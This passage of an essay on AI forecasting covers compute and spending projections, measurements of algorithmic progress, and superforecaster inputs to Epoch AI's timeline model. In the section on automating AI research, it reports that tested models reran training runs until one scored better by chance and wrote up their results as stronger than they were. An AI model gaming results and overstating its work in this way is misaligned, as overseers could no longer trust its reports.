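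The Abilene system costs $22–28 billion. On the same trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone will pay that much unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, growth comes only from better chips and falls from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

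A commenter on the essay, who prefers to count chips instead of dollars, expects a milder slowdown. If chip production keeps growing 1.3 times a year and chips improve 1.2 times a year, compute grows 1.56 times a year, and a factor of 2,000 takes 17 years instead of 22. The disagreement is partly about profits. If demand flattens, chip designers may have to accept lower margins, and the same budget would buy more chips. Nesov replies that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a training system's cost, and that removing all of them would give a one-time saving of 2.8 years. Another forum comment, *4x one-time gain from Nvidia's margin gradually going down*, puts Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre. By the same arithmetic, removing that margin would save less than a year.

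Nesov's slow rate depends on developers continuing to spend as much on each new system as they did on the last. If budgets shrank, growth could fall below 1.4.

### Two forecasts based on chip factories

The compute forecast that AI 2027 published in April 2025 projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. It multiplies a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold gain in the number of chips. The 1.65 figure is based on manufacturing capacity at two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Suppliers of both planned to expand about 1.6-fold a year. The forecast assumes they will beat those plans and double their capacity each year, then divides by 1.2 because newer parts are harder to make.

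After 2027 it expects a third bottleneck, the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. The industry could therefore grow for years by taking over lines that had been making other chips. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. But a share can't go above 100%, and TSMC expands the lines themselves by only about 15% a year. The forecast has growth in chip production falling from 1.65 to around 1.25. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35-fold, yearly output of computing power would grow about 1.7 times. (This assumes normal operation. A war over Taiwan could stop most of the production.)

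Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario project about Europe's position in AI, starts from the AI 2027 team's projection of 435 GW of AI compute by 2030 and lowers it. In its scenario, AI compute grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth slows from a factor of 3.4 in the past to 2.2 in 2026 and an expected 1.25 by 2031.

The main reason is lithography. Leading-edge factories print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes fewer than 100 of these a year. Patel has suggested that they could become the final limit on AI compute after 2028, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 machines will exist by 2031. If they were used only for AI chips, they could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 GW if they spent half their time on AI chips.

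The forecast fits under that ceiling, but the 50% share is an assumption. If AI chips got only 40%, lithography machines could produce enough of them for 310 to 350 GW, while the forecast includes about 340 GW of new capacity. A somewhat smaller share would make lithography the binding limit, so a forecaster building a downside scenario could start by lowering it.

Both forecasts have a growth factor of 1.25, but in AI 2027 it applies to the yearly output of chips, and in Europe 2031 to the total stock, measured in gigawatts. Measuring in gigawatts also leaves out efficiency improvements. AI 2027 shows the power needed per H100e falling from 1.0 kilowatt in 2024 to 0.55 in 2027, a gain of about 1.2 times a year. If that continued, a stock growing 1.25-fold in gigawatts would grow about 1.5-fold in computing power.

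The early years of AI 2027's forecast can already be compared with later estimates. These estimates come from Epoch AI, except for the figure in gigawatts.

| Quantity | AI 2027, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold |
| Growth of the world's stock in 2025 | 2.1× | about 3× |
| Growth of new supply per year, 2024 to 2026 | 2.2–2.3× | 2.5× |
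| Power of AI data centres at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW (Europe 2031) |

The forecast was close on the number of chips and slightly low on growth. Its power figure was half of Europe 2031's estimate, though the two projects may not count the same equipment. A reader who relied on that figure and treated power as the main constraint would have thought the industry was much further from the limit than it was.

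Epoch AI's *AI chips* also gives a recent example of how much measured growth depends on the unit. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips are faster. Over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. These figures can't be used to test the fall to 1.25, because it is expected after 2027.

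### SemiAnalysis cuts its spending forecast

The largest recent downward revision came from SemiAnalysis in November 2026. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* forecasts shipments and prices of more than 85 AI chips (accelerators) up to 2030. For each product, the analysts estimate how many units the industry could make from wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory orders, then reconcile that estimate with a demand count based on actual shipments. They send their update notes to paying subscribers, so the public numbers for this revision come from other people's summaries.

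The revision came on 13 November, 11 days after the previous release. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives the fullest account, and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same totals for 2028 and 2030. The old figures for 2027 and 2029 in the table are calculated from the percentage cuts.

| Year | Old spending forecast | New forecast | Cut | New growth on the year before |
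|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1,040 billion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | about $1,530 billion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis lowered its price forecasts much more than its quantity forecasts, so the near halt in spending growth in 2029 doesn't mean that compute nearly stops growing. For 2030, it cut the area of silicon in AI chips by 15% and the amount of HBM by 12%. If spending falls to 60% of the old forecast and silicon area to 85%, spending per unit of area falls to about 71%. Measured in logarithms, roughly a third of the 2030 spending cut comes from less silicon and two-thirds from lower prices.

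The yearly growth rates differ even more. In the new forecast, silicon area grows 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%. Both area figures are far above the 25% that AI 2027 expected in its central case for those years, once wafers ran short. Although the press reported the new forecast as a slump, it is more optimistic about physical production than AI 2027 was.

The distinction changes a compute forecast by several months. If sales of computing power keep growing by 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a 40% cut in those sales sets the trend back by nearly seven months, and a 15% cut by about two.

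SemiAnalysis expects AI chip prices to fall, partly because of cheaper memory and thinner profit margins at Nvidia. It lowered its forecast of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips by 11% over 2026 to 2030 without changing the number of chips it expects. It also lowered the expected price of Nvidia's Feynman chip from about $110,000 to $98,000, and its successor's from about $191,000 to $118,000, according to 马 (2026), in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象*.

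Some of these savings may not be real for the buyer. SemiAnalysis also expects future chips to draw less power than it had assumed, which explains about 60% of its cut to power demand in 2030. Those chips may be more efficient, or they may just do less computation. Silicon area doesn't show which, so the loss of compute in 2030 could be larger than 15%. In 2028, unlike in later years, lower prices do little to soften the cut, because HBM demand falls by 30%, slightly more than spending.

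In December SemiAnalysis lowered its 2028 forecast again, this time mostly by cutting capacity, while spending per gigawatt hardly changed. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) reports that the forecast for new AI capacity outside China in 2028 fell 25%, from 50.5 to 38 GW, and the spending forecast fell 22%, from $758 billion to $590 billion. OpenAI accounts for 6 GW of the reduction and Meta for 2 GW. The new spending forecast for 2028 is about 19% below the December forecast for 2027, so SemiAnalysis now expects spending to shrink, whereas in November it expected growth.

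Within six weeks, SemiAnalysis cut its central forecast for 2028 from about $1.04 trillion to $590 billion, even though it tracks the industry more closely than almost anyone and 2028 was little more than a year away. An input distribution for chip spending in 2030 should therefore probably span more than a factor of two.

### Borrowed money and full data centres

SemiAnalysis attributed the November cut mainly to slower growth in new revenue at the leading AI developers and greater caution among lenders and shareholders. It also cited the US midterm elections, which delayed 5.8 GW of data centres planned for late 2027 and early 2028. In December, SemiAnalysis expected the developers to add only $20–25 billion of annualised revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, down from $35 billion in the second quarter and $33 billion in the third.

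Finance can limit growth well before the largest companies run out of cash. At the October conference, Patel said that companies other than the giant cloud providers make up nearly half of demand for new construction. Many of these are "neoclouds", young companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. They struggle to raise money without a long-term purchase commitment from a giant cloud provider. A gigawatt of AI data centre cost about $40 billion in 2024 and more than $60 billion by October 2026.

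Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. A few very large deals can dominate a single month, so this comparison exaggerates the decline if June was unusually high.

Some chip makers now help to finance their own sales. Nvidia has begun to support some computing clusters through revenue sharing and similar arrangements, as 李 reports, and Broadcom supplies chips to Anthropic on terms much like instalment payments. If one large customer fails, chip orders, construction and lending can therefore all fall at once, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent. For example, SemiAnalysis's December note says that if OpenAI's business doesn't improve, it may have trouble paying its debts by 2028 and could begin selling computing capacity instead of buying it. A much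 stronger model could reverse that outlook.

Companies that rent out chips described a very different market that autumn. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, quotes the chief executive of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, as saying it was "largely sold out through 2027". CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. These companies have an interest in reporting strong demand, but they would struggle to raise prices this much if demand were falling.

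Rents can help a forecaster tell whether investment is slowing for lack of finance or lack of customers. When lenders hold back, companies build fewer data centres and the existing ones become more valuable, so rents can stay high while investment forecasts fall. If customers lose interest instead, investment and rents fall together. A shortage of finance could end within months if interest rates fell or a large company guaranteed the loans, while a shortage of customers would probably last longer.

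Signs of a slowdown were mixed in late 2026. 马 reports that SpaceX had cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on some older chips. Both decisions are consistent with weaker demand for at least some hardware. But early reports of a slowdown can be wrong. In April, news outlets claimed that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. SemiAnalysis, which reviews each site dozens of times a year, rejected the claim.

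CoreWeave shows how far demand and finance can diverge. While it was turning customers away, its unsecured bonds were yielding close to 15%.

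## Slower algorithmic progress and its dependence on compute

Analysts have to infer algorithmic progress from trained models, whereas they can count chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual historical baseline. Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The central rate is 0.43 OOMs a year, close to the 0.45 in the worked example.

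Several later estimates are higher. The scoring formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, because a year of algorithmic progress raises a model's score as much as multiplying its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Two other methods in the paper gave factors of 10 and 20. Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher with a median of 16, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3, with an interval from 2 to 40.

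### Why the range is so wide

The simpler of the two main ways to get these numbers is to pick a capability level, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. Few models with known training compute reach the same level, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

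The other way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and release date. This uses all the data at once, but the estimate depends on the equation's form. In 2024, Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill later pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than they estimated. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

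Neither approach fully captures post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Most estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test this because it had too few comparable models at different scales. The assumption may matter more to a downside scenario than the choice between 3 and 10.

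### Small experiments and a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs to find out which inventions had produced the efficiency gains. They started from the 2024 estimate, which implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Most individual changes saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including that from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, gave 21.7, but making all the changes together saved a factor of 7.9. They then took estimates from the literature for three changes they had not tested: mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word (a factor of 2), better data (3) and better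 ways of splitting text into units (1.6). Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute in larger models. An LSTM, the standard language model design before 2017, reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs, and measured their loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. They assumed that 1.9 of the loss was unavoidable and fitted the rest to a power law:

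loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss. With about 30 times more compute, the Transformer reached a lower loss, and the LSTM needed 29 times the Transformer's compute to match it. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

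They also trained a Transformer with four of its later refinements undone. Its α was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so these refinements save a roughly constant proportion of compute.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. OpenAI's 2020 advice, known as Kaplan scaling, gave too little weight to data. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with Chinchilla scaling. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in the small models on which OpenAI had based its advice, but more in larger ones.

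In the version of the paper that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference, these methods together accounted for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. Scale-dependent methods contributed 2,700-fold, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A later revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold, the product of 352 from the change of design, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else. The scale-dependent share hardly changed, at 88%, but the unexplained gap between the total and 22,000 doubled, from about 3.2-fold to 6.5-fold.

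These totals depend on a long extrapolation. As Ho notes, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest training budgets in the comparison are about five orders of magnitude higher. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the revised total would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the ones tested.

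Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the effect of scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, though at clearly different rates.

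### When slower compute slows the algorithms too

Forethought uses the paper to ask what would have happened if training runs had never grown. With the actual growth in compute, the paper's extrapolation gives a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been about 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months or so instead of every 7. (Both figures use the earlier version of the paper, and the revision would probably lower them.)

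At constant compute, algorithmic progress falls from 0.54 to 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, so about half of it depended on the growth of compute. Most of the remaining half came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Without another invention of that size, progress would be much slower still.

In the worked example, the milestone is 5 OOMs away, algorithmic progress is 0.45 OOMs a year, and compute growth is normally 0.40. The table shows the wait for the milestone if a fixed share of that algorithmic progress rises and falls in proportion to compute growth. The share is zero, half (roughly Forethought's result) or 89% (the scale-dependent share in the paper).

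| Compute growth, OOMs a year | Algorithms unaffected | Half follows compute | 89% follows compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.9 years | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.20 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.10 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 101 |

All three assumptions fit the same history and give the same central forecast. Their forecasts differ only when compute growth slows, so a forecaster can't choose between them by checking how well the model reproduces the past trend. When algorithmic progress depends on compute, the two inputs are also correlated, which makes very slow progress more likely. The table includes only the compute used in training runs, but researchers also need chips for experiments, which METR's time-horizon model accounts for explicitly.

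The last column is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that future inventions will resemble those of 2012 to 2023. Forethought notes that the same findings could justify a higher estimate. If each new scale of compute makes different methods useful, past discoveries are a weaker guide to how many remain, and there may be more to find at 10²⁷ FLOP than there were at 10¹⁸. Larger experiments also make good methods easier to recognise. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, whereas in a small test the advantage might look like noise. For a forecaster who expects compute to stall, however, this second point supports a lower estimate, because researchers would have trouble finding the next such method without larger experiments.

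Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then made them larger every year without changing anything else. The usual method would still show years of algorithmic progress, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency in such a series of models appears to grow about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

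A forecaster therefore has to measure the milestone and the growth rate against the same baseline. If 5 OOMs means 100,000 times the compute with today's algorithms, dividing by a rate of progress measured against LSTMs will make the forecast too early, even if growth in compute never slows.

Scale dependence also affects the rules on training compute discussed at the start. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so it also recommends restricting algorithmic research. Forethought argues that if much of that fall happened only because training runs kept growing, the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

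### Better data as the missing factor

Ho doubts that scale explains everything. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Ho thinks much of the difference comes from their training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, some of it written by larger models. DistilBERT, an early example of learning from a larger model, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho also points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

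In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) tested how much newer data and newer model recipes each contributed to progress. They combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

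Measured together, data and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain implied by multiplying their separate gains (12.0 × 3.7). Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall in their ablations. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

Byrnes reaches a similar rate from a single case. Nanochat, a small open-source project, trains a model that matches GPT-2's performance for $73, while GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to data, 5 to learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. The last three factors multiply to a 100-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, estimates that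 learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

If progress comes mainly from data, a slowdown in compute should do less damage, because people can keep improving data without larger training runs. That would put the forecast nearer the first column of the table. But most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same large web crawl, and better selection can improve the data only up to a limit. They have no reason to expect synthetic data to fail, but say that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage, would stall if it did. The gains they measured may also be smaller in frontier models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

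*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), turns these possibilities into scenarios. In one, developers run out of useful data. In another, synthetic data is plentiful but new algorithms can't extract much from it. Small, specialised systems dominate the market in both cases. Ever-larger models remain important only in a third scenario, where there is progress in both data and algorithms. A forum post that links to researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that data will run out between 2028 and 2031, the same years in which chip growth slows in several of the compute forecasts above.

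### Weighting four studies into one distribution

When estimates differ this much, a forecaster can choose one or combine several. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, combines four. It examines whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human researchers. In its model, this requires the systems to take over new research tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough.

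The second condition depends on efficiency growth. Tadepalli measures this growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year.

| Evidence on efficiency | Rate | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 (the 8.4-month halving) | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
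| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

The price data gets half the weight because it is the only one of the four that measures the cost of running models. The weights are based on judgment, and the weighted average is 0.92. Tadepalli then averages the widths of the four studies' intervals in the same way and draws efficiency growth from a single lognormal distribution with a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02.

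With this method, the slowest estimate shifts the centre of the pooled distribution slightly but has almost no other effect. The fourth source has a weight of one in six, but in the pooled distribution a rate of 0.09 or less is almost six standard deviations below the centre, with a probability of a few in a billion.

Averaging the four distributions themselves, with the same weights and widths, gives almost the same median, 0.96. But the 10th percentile falls from 0.55 to about 0.10, or from a factor of 1.7 a year to 1.1. As in the earlier example with five forecasters, averaging whole distributions keeps the possibility of slow progress in the forecast. Averaging them this way is better for a downside scenario here, because the sources partly disagree about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

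Tadepalli draws the model's six inputs from three types of distribution. Efficiency growth and the growth of AI time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) follow lognormal distributions. The growth of research staff and a number describing how many long tasks AI research contains follow log-uniform distributions, in which two intervals are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio. The share of time-horizon growth due to software and the ease of substituting one research task for another follow uniform distributions. The uniform and log-uniform distributions have hard limits, so no simulation draws a value for those four inputs outside the published range.

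The simulation draws all six independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves can still be related. The software share, for example, is calculated from the growth of training compute and an estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.27 a year. If algorithmic progress were only 0.42, the bottom of the efficiency range, the same formula would give a software share of about 0.22. The simulation never draws a share below 0.31, and it is as likely to pair slow efficiency growth with a high software share as with a low one.

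Treating efficiency growth and the takeover of research tasks as independent makes it less likely that both are slow. In 200,000 draws, efficiency growth is fast enough in 56% and the takeover of research tasks in 85%. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws and neither in 7%. If the two conditions coincided as often as their separate rates allow, both would hold in 56% of draws and neither in 15%. Tadepalli says that the 49% is not a probability that such an acceleration will happen, and finds that efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, progress never accelerates in this way.

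### Whether automated research can keep the rate up

Some forecasters expect research labour to make up for scarce compute. If AI systems can do the work of many more researchers, they might find improvements that don't need larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that data work looks especially suitable, because an automated researcher can train small models on different data and see which does best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration driven by automated research but not stop it. Ho is more doubtful, and asks why people haven't already found these improvements if they are easy to find.

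AI systems are doing more of the research work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents still did less than people. These figures measure effort rather than discoveries. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured results by randomly assigning people to one of two AI models and asking them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the task had a clear goal and a number to optimise, and Byrnes argues that this kind of improvement has a ceiling, since a script can't use more than 100% of a chip.

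In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to what the optimistic view requires. It asked two AI models to invent a post-training method as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. The model also seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

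Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. A person would have to check every result, which reduces the labour saved. Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data also fell short of it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of the human method.

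This result comes from one hard task. Owen and Bye compared the models with a published, successful human method, not with a typical human attempt, which might well fail too. They also say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, so the result could soon be out of date. It is good evidence that AI systems could not yet replace human inventors of training methods in autumn 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether they could in 2028.

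For a downside scenario, the resources each attempt requires may matter as much as its score. A company could run a thousand such projects and keep the best result, but at 3,000 GPU-hours each, that would take three million GPU-hours, plus staff to check the claims. If chips were scarce, automated researchers would need the same chips as the training runs they were supposed to make more efficient.

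## Superforecasters' estimates in Epoch AI's timeline model

Forecasters without their own estimates of slow growth can put someone else's into an existing model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar (2023) took Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive, replaced its growth rates for spending and algorithms with much lower ones from a forecasting tournament, and left most of the rest unchanged. The median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2065.

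### How the Direct Approach model works

Epoch AI released the model in May 2023. It defines transformative AI as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Each simulation draws a compute requirement, T, and then checks year by year whether a developer could meet it:

A × I × F > T

A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I is the spending on the largest training run, and F is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of simulations that pass this test by 2050.

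The requirement comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a language model's error falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. The smaller the avoidable error, the more text a perfect statistical judge must read to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI assumes that AI would be transformative if its scientific writing could fool a human judge over enough text. It represents the required length as a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (pieces of words), based on the length of a typical scientific manuscript.

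Human judges need more text than a perfect judge would to tell an AI model's writing from a person's. The ratio of these two amounts is called the slowdown factor, and its median in the timeline model is 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The name refers to the slowness of the judge, not of AI progress. A higher value makes the forecast date earlier, because a less accurate AI model can still fool a slow judge.

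Epoch AI took these numbers from a poll of its own staff and calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective in the model. With the scaling law's central values, cutting the avoidable error tenfold takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so moving the slowdown factor from its 15th to its 85th percentile lowers the compute requirement by nearly 10 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI then adjusted the requirement twice. First, it reduced the probability of low values, since training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Second, it reasoned that the method gives an upper bound, because developers might find an approach that needs less compute than imitating human text. It therefore multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

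Until Epoch AI turned off the model's interactive features in March 2024, users could enter the growth inputs as 80% intervals. Many of the model's inputs are lognormal, but the two that the tournament replaced, spending growth and the basic rate of algorithmic progress, follow normal distributions. In the model, spending levels off at a share of world output, typically about 0.14%, and algorithmic gains level off at a total of typically about 5 orders of magnitude.

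### What the tournament asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts on AI, other global threats or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on the threats themselves.

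Of the 169 people, only 31 or 32 superforecasters and at most 21 experts answered the questions relevant here. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was how much less compute would be needed by 2024 and 2030 to do the same task as AlexNet, a 2012 model that classified photographs from a collection called ImageNet.

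The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote the teams' reasons for expecting slow growth. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for years, and Meta and Google were cutting costs. The Chinchilla result, published that spring, suggested that developers lacked enough text to train much larger models, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another team wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

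OpenAI's public list of efficient ImageNet models showed a 44-fold efficiency gain in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Some forecasters thought such a fast rate would not last. Forecasters also noticed that nobody seemed to be submitting entries to the list, and the lowest forecasts assumed that no one would work on the problem again.

### The new inputs and the new dates

The table compares Epoch AI's defaults at the time with the tournament's values. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals.

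| Input | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, OOMs a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91.4% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Starting cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |

For spending growth, neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's. The model then gives these results:

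| Output | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth accounts for more of the change than any other input, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost has little effect. At the midpoints of the ranges, spending growth falls from 0.21 to 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithmic progress falls from about 0.29 to 0.10. The figures for algorithmic progress include a factor, typically 0.66, that the model uses to convert progress in image recognition into progress toward transformative AI. The sum of the two rates falls from about 0.50 to 0.13. Chips keep improving at Epoch AI's default rate.

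The probability by 2100 changes much less than the probability by 2050. Even with Epoch AI's inputs, one in five simulations doesn't reach transformative AI this century, mostly because the sampled compute requirement is very high. Faster growth makes little difference in those simulations once spending and algorithmic progress approach their ceilings.

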